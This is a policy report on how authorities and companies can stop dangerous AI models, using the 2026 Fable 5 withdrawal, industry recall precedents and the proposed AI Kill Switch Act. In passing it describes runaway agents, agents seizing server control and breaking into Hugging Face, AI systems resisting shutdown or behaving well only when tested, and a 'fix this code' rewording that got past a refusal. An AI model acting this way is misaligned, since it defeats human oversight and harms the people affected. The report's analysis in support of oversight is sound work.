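Courts have tried to issue worldwide orders against internet companies, with mixed results. In 2017 Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results everywhere. Google then persuaded a federal judge in California to rule that the order was unenforceable in the United States. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a post worldwide, as long as international law allowed it. An AI developer that received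 a global shutdown order from a foreign court would probably make the same arguments as Google, though it might obey anyway if it wanted to keep doing business in that country.

No authority can order everyone to shut down their copies, so authorities have to warn one another. Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, governs much of what European officials may share. It protects trade secrets and source code, but it does not prevent the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. They may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality, but the article does not oblige anyone to warn a country that is under attack. In an emergency, officials without such an agreement could still send a warning that leaves out confidential details. However, the most useful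 details would be the model's version and the internet addresses it was using, and a developer might well regard those as confidential.

The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, have no arrangement for enforcing each other's orders, but they have agreed to warn each other. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported on 21 September that Washington was proposing a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Less than a week later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

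Nobody has publicly explained how the U.S.-China channel will work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing an agreement to establish the channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Australia's experience with an inbox that staff checked once a day suggests that staffing matters a great deal.

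Both governments will also have reasons not to send an alert, since it would reveal that a laboratory had lost control of a model, and perhaps how capable the model was. The receiving government might suspect a trick to make its own companies pause. And the channel carries only a warning, so the receiving government would still need the legal power and the technical means to act.

It could still be valuable, because an attack by a runaway AI system may look like an attack by a state. *Infinite Potential*, a paper from the US research institute RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second round, set about a week later. A key need was to identify the attacker reliably, because this would shape how the United States responded to other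 countries. A prompt message from a government admitting that the agents came from one of its country's laboratories might prevent retaliation, even if neither side yet knew how to stop the agents.

### Last-resort measures

If a dangerous system had spread across the world's computers, no list of companies to order would be complete. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a preliminary study for RAND, examined three extreme measures that a government could in principle take quickly and alone:

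- Damaging electronics over a wide area with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion at high altitude.
- Shutting down the global internet.
- Releasing a specialised AI system to find and disable the rogue one.

Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) summarises the study as finding that none of the options is reliable and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also threaten power grids and hospitals, and a system with copies on several continents could survive it. The internet has no central switch, so shutting it down would take the cooperation of many network operators in countries that may not agree on the danger. A shutdown would also cut the connections that those operators, and everyone else responding to the emergency, use to coordinate. Copies already on local servers could keep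 running without the internet.

The specialised AI system seems the least destructive option, but somebody would have to build and test it before the emergency, when the AI it is meant to stop does not yet exist. It would also have to enter computers around the world without their owners' permission, so its makers would need a reliable way to stop it too.

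## What is lost when a widely used AI system is stopped?

Stopping a widely used AI system immediately hurts everyone who relies on it, even if the alarm turns out to be false. This is a major reason companies and authorities hesitate to use their powers. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 did limited visible damage, mostly because customers could go back to older models. A stop that lasted longer or cut off a whole supplier could do far more damage.

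### How businesses come to depend on a few models

Many businesses use a frontier model without dealing with its developer. On 9 June, GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and writing software, added Claude Fable 5 to ten versions of its coding assistant Copilot, from desktop programs to a phone app (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft also offered the model through Foundry, a service other companies use to build agents. If the travel agency had bought its booking assistant from one of those companies, it might not have known it depended on Anthropic. GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) records a smaller disruption on 1 August, when a fault at the model's supplier made Fable 5 unreliable in Copilot.

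A withdrawal also interrupts work in progress. Suppose the travel agency's assistant has paid for a customer's flight and has just sent a booking to a hotel when the model is withdrawn. The model keeps no data between requests, but the program around it stores a record of the task, so another model can in principle take over. If the hotel's reply never arrived, though, the record doesn't show whether the booking went through. The replacement then risks paying twice if it books again, or leaving the customer without a room if it doesn't.

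Engineers can reduce this problem by saving progress after each step and giving every payment a unique number, so that the hotel's system rejects a duplicate. They still have to test the replacement, since it may interpret the same instructions differently. Half-finished changes to a hospital's medication records are much more dangerous than half-finished computer code, which can usually wait for a person to look at it.

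### What customers lost in June

Anthropic announced the suspension at 8:50 pm Eastern time, about three and a half hours after the government's order, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of the company's notice on an outage-tracking site. Amazon's cloud customers learned at 9:26 pm that Amazon was revoking access in every region at Anthropic's request, as IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) shows. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot but kept other Claude models available.

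Claude Marketplaces, an unofficial digest, reported that new sessions with Claude switched to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, while software set to use Fable 5 specifically got an error. Businesses with such software had to change a setting, or their products stopped working.

The fallback, Opus 4.8, began returning more errors than usual 73 minutes after the suspension notice, according to IsDown, and did so again for 42 minutes on 17 June, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Six days later, several Claude models had errors at once, as The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026) reported. Anthropic has not blamed a rush of users from Fable 5 for these errors, and Opus 4.8 had also had errors earlier in the week of the suspension.

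Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure probably counts everyone who could have used it. There seems to be no public estimate of customers' losses from the withdrawal.

### Did defenders lose more than attackers?

The loudest complaints came from people who protect computer systems. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) quotes the letter as saying the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

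They argued that attackers could switch to other models with similar abilities, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An attacker can switch the same day, whereas a bank's security team may need approval for a new tool. Defenders also need the ability that worried the government, because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, had been shown the research paper behind the order by Anthropic, and she supported this argument with details from it. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave Fable 5 code containing known or deliberately planted flaws and asked for a security review, which it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code" instead, the model complied, and they took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders make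 the same request every day, so she thinks no filter could block it without making the model worse at defence.

SC Media reports that Zack Korman, cofounder of an AI security company, replied that the letter's statements "contradict each other". The signatories had called Anthropic's models good but "not uniquely good" at this work. If so, defenders could switch to other models too, and losing Fable 5 was mostly an inconvenience.

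The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, because withdrawing it took a tool away from vetted defenders but from few, if any, attackers. But as Korman also pointed out, most defenders never had access to it.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, writes that his colleagues fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release with an earlier Mythos model. He adds that by late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but only 97 of the flaws, about 6%, had patches. These figures show that the models find real flaws in important software. They also suggest that two weeks without Mythos 5 delayed few repairs, since the projects already had far more known flaws than they could fix. Krikorian himself says the scarce resource is the capacity to sort and patch flaws.

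Some of the losses continued after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic added a filter to settle the dispute, and when it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the filter blocks routine debugging while adversaries carry on with other models. She gives no figures for either claim. Security experts also told Axios that other developers might remove useful abilities from their models to avoid a similar order.

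### Europe's dependence on American models

The order alarmed European politicians across the political spectrum. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis quotes the French MP Philippe Latombe calling it a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella, on the far right, called it a reminder that AI is a matter of national sovereignty, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States. A European Commission spokesman said it illustrated Europe's need for more technological sovereignty.

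Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, doubts that the United States was targeting Europe. Officials reportedly at first wanted the model withdrawn for everyone, and the order singled out foreigners only because export law makes that distinction. He still criticises the distinction, because it barred a French expert protecting a hospital from using the model but not an American criminal.

This account of the withdrawal is convincing, since Americans lost the models too. But access was restored less evenly. Four days after vetted American organisations got Mythos 5 back, Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

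It hardly matters to a hospital in Lyon whether Washington meant to cut it off from an AI model. Elly Rostoum, in a commentary for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, argues that the United States showed it can withdraw access on its own, immediately and worldwide. Christakis agrees that the dependence is real but sees it as a problem for every country. He also rejects the view that Europe is better off without these models, because its banks and hospitals need them to find security flaws before attackers do.

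A European supplier would reduce the dependence if its models were good enough. Running an open-weight model on one's own servers is the surest protection, but nobody can recall such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

### The CrowdStrike failure

A failure in July 2024 gives some idea of what happens when thousands of organisations suddenly lose software they depend on, which the June withdrawal was too mild to show. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to a program that watches Windows computers for attacks. The computers crashed, and many could not restart normally.

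Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and doctors' surgeries in England lost access to patient records. Researchers later found disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose services they could measure. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

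CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and restoring roughly 99% of them took about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days because it could not work out where its crews were. So a product's market share is a poor guide to the damage its loss would do, and repairs can take far longer than the original mistake.

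Losing a hosted AI model should be less serious than the CrowdStrike outage in two ways. The customer's computers keep running, and the developer can restore the model for everyone without anyone visiting each machine. But the loss could last longer. CrowdStrike knew what was wrong and wanted its customers back online as soon as possible, whereas a model withdrawn because it is dangerous stays off until somebody is satisfied that it is safe. That took 19 days for Fable 5, and it might never happen for another model.

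Customers of a large AI supplier might also struggle to find a replacement. If a supplier with 40% of all usage disappeared, the others would have to increase their capacity by two-thirds to take on its customers. They are unlikely to have that many idle chips.

### How preparation lowers the cost

A business first has to know which models it uses. Forrester's *Total Recall* advises companies to ask their suppliers how they choose models and how they will announce changes. Some suppliers can provide an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components inside a product.

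The easiest fallback is an older model from the same developer, because it needs the fewest changes. But it may fail at the same time as the newer one, and the developer may stop offering it. Claude Marketplaces reported that Anthropic retired two older models on 15 June, three days into the suspension. A second supplier is safer. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests a system that can switch immediately to another model if the government orders one offline.

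Someone has to set up a fallback model in advance. According to Anthropic's help pages, the company's own apps automatically switch models when a safety filter blocks a request, but businesses that connect their software directly to a model must configure a fallback themselves. A sensible business would also send a small share of its real work to the fallback model every week, to find problems before an emergency.

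People may have to take over the most important services. Many hospitals can work on paper for a few hours if their computers fail. This becomes harder if a hospital has replaced the staff who knew how to do the work, or if its remaining staff haven't practised for years.

The developer can limit the losses by stopping the system in stages. It might cut off casual users first and give hospitals and utilities an hour to switch to a fallback. A customer with a tested fallback would need no more than 90 minutes, which Anthropic says was the length of the government's ultimatum in June. Advance notice is riskier if the customer is the source of the danger, or if an agent that reads the customer's email might learn of the shutdown. The developer could telephone a named person at each essential service instead of sending an email.

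### What continuity rules already require

Financial firms in the EU already have to do much of this. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and most other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. All but the very smallest firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, they also need an exit plan that identifies alternatives. A hosted AI model probably counts as a digital service under these rules.

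An exit plan mainly helps a bank move to another supplier in an orderly way, which can take months. The yearly test would better prepare it for an overnight withdrawal, as long as the bank tests the sudden loss of a model. DORA also lets European supervisors oversee technology companies on which the financial system depends. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

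Rules for other sectors are less specific. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many energy, transport, water and health organisations to plan how to keep operating during disruptions and to manage risks from their suppliers, but several countries were late to pass the national laws that put it into effect. American hospitals must plan how to protect electronic patient data and continue critical processes in an emergency. Neither set of rules expressly requires organisations to have a replacement for an AI model.

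### When is a stop worth its cost?

Suppose an authority suspects that a model is dangerous but isn't sure. A stop costs an amount C even if the suspicion is wrong. Waiting for better evidence costs nothing if the suspicion is wrong, but causes extra harm H if it is right. If p is the probability that the danger is real, the expected cost of waiting is p × H, so the authority should stop the model when

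p > C / H

If a full stop costs $100 million and waiting would allow $1 billion of harm, the authority should stop the system once it thinks the harm is more than 10% likely.

A company may decide differently because other people suffer most of the harm. If it paid the full cost of stopping but only a tenth of the cost of the harm, it would have no financial reason to stop until it was certain. Officials also have reasons to delay, since people notice an unnecessary shutdown but can't see the disaster that a justified one prevented.

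Suppose the authority could also throttle the model, which would cost $10 million and prevent 60% of the harm. Suppose also that tested fallbacks would cut the cost of either measure by 70%.

| | Without fallbacks | With tested fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of throttling | $10 million | $3 million |
| Cost of a full stop | $100 million | $30 million |
| Throttle when the danger is more likely than | 1.7% | 0.5% |
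| Stop completely when it is more likely than | 22.5% | 6.75% |

Throttling lets the authority act on much weaker evidence. It also raises the threshold for a full stop from 10% to 22.5%, because preventing the 40% of the harm that throttling leaves must now outweigh the extra losses from a full stop. Fallbacks lower the thresholds for both throttling and stopping.

H is the hardest number to estimate in practice. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. A score like this might have helped in June, when the two sides disagreed about these points. It would be of little use for assessing a model that misbehaves on its own.

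The benefit of throttling is also uncertain. If an agent needs only a few requests to steal a password, slowing it down may prevent almost none of the harm. The authority must then choose between a full stop and waiting, and in this example fallbacks would lower its threshold for stopping from 10% to 3%.

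## What do emergency stops in other industries show?

Aircraft and driverless cars are easier to stop than AI models, largely because each one is registered and its owner needs official permission to operate it. Most of the delay comes from deciding whether the evidence is good enough to justify a stop. In the best-documented cases, someone had already suffered serious harm before the stop.

### Securities trading

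Knight Capital, an American broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares until a software fault cost it more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US markets regulator (the Securities and Exchange Commission), explains how the fault led to the loss.

In late July 2012, a technician at Knight installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent the firm's orders to the exchanges. The eighth still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that program on. The old program was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had accidentally disabled that function in 2005 while changing other code, and never retested it.

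| Time on 1 August 2012 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 am | Knight's system starts emailing staff about an error that names the old program. It sends 97 of these emails before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 am | The market opens. The eighth server starts sending orders without end, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| 9:30 to about 10:15 am | Staff look for the fault while the system keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven healthy servers, which makes those servers run the old program too |
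| About 10:15 am | Knight stops the orders |

By then 212 small customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. It lost an average of roughly $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit either. On average, the unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have cut the system off almost at once. One of Knight's trading groups already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

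Knight's staff also tried to repair the system before disconnecting it. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on "when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market". OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts addresses the same weakness, but 30 minutes would have been far too long at Knight.

The company agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block duplicate orders, orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders with an obviously wrong price or size. The controls must check each order immediately before it reaches the market.

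Knight had completed the yearly review and certification that the rule also requires. Its compliance staff had listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the order router failed. The chief executive signed the certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. AI companies could easily comply with a stop duty in the same way, by certifying the controls they have without checking which are missing.

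EU law expressly requires a kill switch, which Rule 15c3-5 does not. Since January 2018, it has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders on every trading venue immediately. Firms must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that they can cancel only the faulty orders. A kill switch would have helped Knight only partly, because cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, and the firm would still have had to stop the servers from sending new ones.

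Exchanges can also halt the whole market. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US stock trading pauses for 15 minutes. It pauses again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%, although the first two limits don't apply late in the afternoon. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide anything during the fall, because officials set the limits and the length of each pause beforehand. But these halts respond only to a fall in the whole market. When Knight's errors moved 37 stocks by more than 10%, some up and some down, the index barely changed, even though the errors nearly destroyed the firm.

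### Aviation

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off and killed all 157. On both flights, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Regulators abroad grounded the 737 MAX before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified it. China did so on 11 March. The same day, the FAA told other authorities in its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) that it had sent staff to support the investigation. Britain and the EU followed China on 12 March, and Canada on 13 March. Some airlines did not wait for a regulator. Ethiopian Airlines grounded its 737 MAX 8s and several others followed, according to Loyola University Chicago's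 *Grounding*.

The FAA kept reaffirming that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019), and grounded it only on the afternoon of 13 March. By then the EU's aviation agency and at least 42 countries had acted, and Boeing itself was recommending a worldwide suspension, AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports.

The evidence behind the US order was still modest. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) cites new information from the wreckage and better satellite tracking data, which showed "some similarities" between the crashes. The agency acted because a shared cause was possible, without saying it knew the cause. The other regulators had acted on even less evidence, essentially because two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months. Their decisions look right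 in hindsight, though it is easier to ground an aircraft that another country builds.

The 135 days between the first crash and the US grounding order matter more than the last three days before the order. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2019, a congressional committee disclosed that an internal FAA analysis had estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had no rule specifying what level of estimated risk required a grounding.

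The order took effect immediately. It applied to US airlines everywhere and to everyone else in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could land as planned but not take off again, and airlines could get permits to fly empty aircraft to storage. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone who thought the order unlawful had 60 days to ask a court to review it, but the aircraft stayed on the ground in the meantime.

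The Boeing 737 MAX took 20 months to return to service. The FAA signed the order lifting the grounding on 18 November 2020, after reviewing the automated flight control system. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* describes four design changes, including new routes for some of the wiring, and a required sensor test and trial flight for each aircraft. Airlines also had to retrain their pilots and carry out maintenance, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2022). Other countries made their own decisions, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023.

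These conditions were public, and they applied to each aircraft as well as to the design. The closest AI equivalent is the list of conditions that Italy's data protection authority published in 2023 for ChatGPT's return. Anthropic negotiated Fable 5's return in private.

### Driverless cars

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

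California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met Cruise the next day. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise's video ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from the company mentioned that it had moved again. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and did not receive the full video until 13 October.

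Cruise said it had shown the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) published the findings. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials began. The investigators concluded that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video for the DMV, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted it. Staff had decided to show the video without commentary, so nobody pointed out the dragging. The staff were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first collision.

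Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators and could not determine for certain which video the DMV saw. One meeting that afternoon does support its account, because city officials watched the full video without technical problems, noticed the second movement and asked about it. But a bad connection can't explain why Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. The company later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

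The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the video. That morning Cruise's chief executive had called the department's director to ask for another solution. Among its grounds, the DMV cited that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The second ground is particularly useful to a regulator that depends on a company for its evidence, because it lets the regulator stop the product if the company withholds that evidence.

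Cruise could request a hearing, which the DMV had to hold within 21 days, but the request did not pause the suspension. Police could impound any car that violated the suspension, which had no end date. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise had to satisfy the department to get the permits back but could keep testing with a safety driver on board.

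Within days Cruise paused its driverless cars in every other market. It then recalled the software that had made the car pull over. The recall covered 950 units, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023). Cruise updated its supervised test cars remotely and had to repair the driverless ones before they returned to service. It had not resumed driverless rides when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

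California acted faster and more narrowly in November 2026. On 5 November, three cars run by Waymo, another robotaxi company, drove into a closed construction zone, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways but let it continue on other roads, Paoletto reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in its other markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

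*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars at the end of the month. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a recall earlier in the year. A software recall can reach every car and still fail to fix the fault. A company that retrains a misbehaving AI model could easily find that the fault remains, too.

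Rules that California adopted in 2026 also set short time limits for autonomous vehicle companies. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits, and companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports. By contrast, the EU's AI Act only requires developers to act "immediately".

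### Recalls that never finish

Cruise could repair its whole fleet because it owned every car. A manufacturer that has sold its product needs thousands of owners to cooperate. In medicine, it may be safer to leave a faulty product in place.

In October 2007 the American company Medtronic stopped selling Sprint Fidelis leads, the wires that connect an implanted defibrillator to the heart, because some of them were fracturing. A broken lead can give the patient needless shocks or fail to deliver a life-saving one. Doctors had already implanted about 268,000 of them worldwide. Medtronic could take back unsold stock, but it advised against routinely removing working leads, because the operation was riskier than the fault. Doctors monitored the patients instead, and most of the leads stayed in place.

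Recalls of privately owned vehicles with software faults show how repairs tail off when they depend on owners' cooperation. In April 2023 International Motors began notifying owners of trucks that could move unexpectedly because of a software error. Three years later it had repaired 3,076 of 4,199 trucks, or 73%, with only 213 of those repairs made in the final year (NHTSA, *Recall Annual Report 23V119*, 2026). Over the same period, Chrysler repaired 115,664 of 131,700 vehicles, or 88%, whose software could stall the engine (NHTSA, *Recall Annual Report 23V265*, 2026). Operators who run a model on their own servers would probably respond faster than truck owners, but a developer shouldn't expect all of them to respond.

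### The four regimes compared

| | Securities trading | Aviation | Driverless cars in California | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it | The trading firm; exchanges, for the whole market | Airlines and each country's regulator | The company and the DMV | The manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| On what evidence | A preset limit | For the 737 MAX, a possible shared cause of two crashes | An unreasonable risk, or misleading safety information | For an FDA order, a reasonable probability of serious harm or death |
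| How fast | At once if automatic; 45 minutes at Knight | 3 days after the second crash, 135 after the first | 22 days for Cruise, 6 for Waymo | Sales can stop at once; repairs or removals may take years |
| How completely | All new orders; completed trades stand | All flights in each country that orders it | Every driverless car covered by the permit | Many units may stay in use |
| Who permits the restart | Nobody for a market-wide halt, which ends on schedule; usually the firm itself after its own fault | Each country's regulator | The DMV | The manufacturer, with FDA clearance for significant changes |

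### What AI lacks

Knight and the 737 MAX both show the value of setting a threshold in advance and connecting it to an action. AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds, and nobody has a measure of a model's danger as simple as a share index. But operators can already count what an agent spends, how many messages it sends and how many outside computers it contacts. If the travel agency had capped its booking assistant's payment account at $5,000 an hour, it would have limited the overnight damage without knowing anything about the model. The cap has to block the payment, because only emailing somebody who is asleep would repeat Knight's mistake.

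The bigger problem is the lack of a register. Every airliner has a registration number, and Cruise could count its 950 driverless cars, but in July 2026 OpenAI had no complete list of the running copies of its own model. A developer could keep a register of its checkpoints and the servers that run them at fairly low cost. Regulators could require one for frontier models without making difficult judgments about which models are dangerous.

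AI developers in the United States and the EU also need no general licence to run a model. If a regulator suspends a permit, continuing to operate is itself illegal, and the company has to show it has fixed the fault. Without a permit to suspend, the authority must first find a law the company has broken. The US Commerce Department avoided this problem in June 2026 by creating a licence requirement in a letter. The requirement worked for a few weeks, but its legal basis was doubtful.

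Of the features that made these stops work, AI comes closest to having the duty to stop first and argue later. Anthropic stopped first in June, and the EU's untested interim measures would work in much the same way. But AI lacks a quick review afterwards. Cruise could have had a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, whereas Anthropic waited about six months for the first ruling on the Pentagon's designations. A prompt hearing makes a stop based on thin evidence easier to accept, because a mistaken stop would not last long.

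### Products that cannot copy themselves

These comparisons do not hold for AI models with open or stolen weights, which nobody can recall. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours, so a register could be out of date the day after a leak. A grounded 737 stays parked, and Boeing needs a factory to make another. Aircraft and drugs also cannot copy themselves or act to avoid a recall, as an AI system might.

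It is weaker for models that run only on servers their developer controls, because one company can reach every copy, as with Cruise's fleet. Securities regulation also offers a partial answer to systems that resist shutdown. Rule 15c3-5 puts checks controlled by the broker between the trading program and the market, so they don't depend on the program to stop itself. Similar checks on an AI agent's credentials and network connections could work even if the agent tried to keep going, as long as it could not reach them. That condition can be hard to meet, as OpenAI's agents showed in July when they took administrator control of a shared server.

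The objection applies most strongly to restarting. The FAA could trust its test flights because an aircraft doesn't fly differently when an inspector is on board. A model that recognised a test might behave well until the regulator let it back into service. Regulators would need other evidence before permitting a restart, such as records of the model's behaviour in real use, and would have to keep the controls in place afterwards.

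## What would the proposed shutdown laws change, and who should decide?

The main American proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to slow down or shut down a frontier model. Officials would have a power written for this purpose, with a right of appeal, instead of having to stretch an export rule to cover it. But as drafted, the Act probably would not have applied to either of the two incidents its sponsors cite. A British proposal would let a minister shut down data centres, but the House of Commons did not adopt it. One of the main objections to both proposals is that they leave the decision to a single politician.

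### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Two members of the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that offers such a system to others if the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

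A cloud platform that resells a frontier model could meet both tests. The travel agency with the runaway booking assistant could not.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

The cybersecurity agency CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as throttling a system or returning it to an older version, but could decide against them. CISA would also publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but these would not be due until day 180, so companies might have to comply with the rules for three months before receiving that guidance.

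The Secretary's emergency power depends on a "covered incident", of which the bill lists four kinds:

1. A system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. A system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
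4. A system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario, and its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised access to its own weights.

An order would then go through these stages:

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The company reports the incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders proportionate action | None |
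| The company preserves the weights and operating records, notifies operators and users, and confirms that it has obeyed | "As soon as practicable" |
| CISA verifies this by audit, remote data or inspection | None |
| The company petitions the Secretary to reconsider; the order stays in force | 48 hours after the order |
| The Secretary answers; silence counts as a refusal | 5 days after the petition |
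| The company asks a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order | 60 days after the order; no deadline for the court |

The duty to verify improves on existing law. OpenAI at first missed a running checkpoint in July, and an outside check might have found it sooner. The duty to preserve the weights would also let investigators study the model after the company had stopped it.

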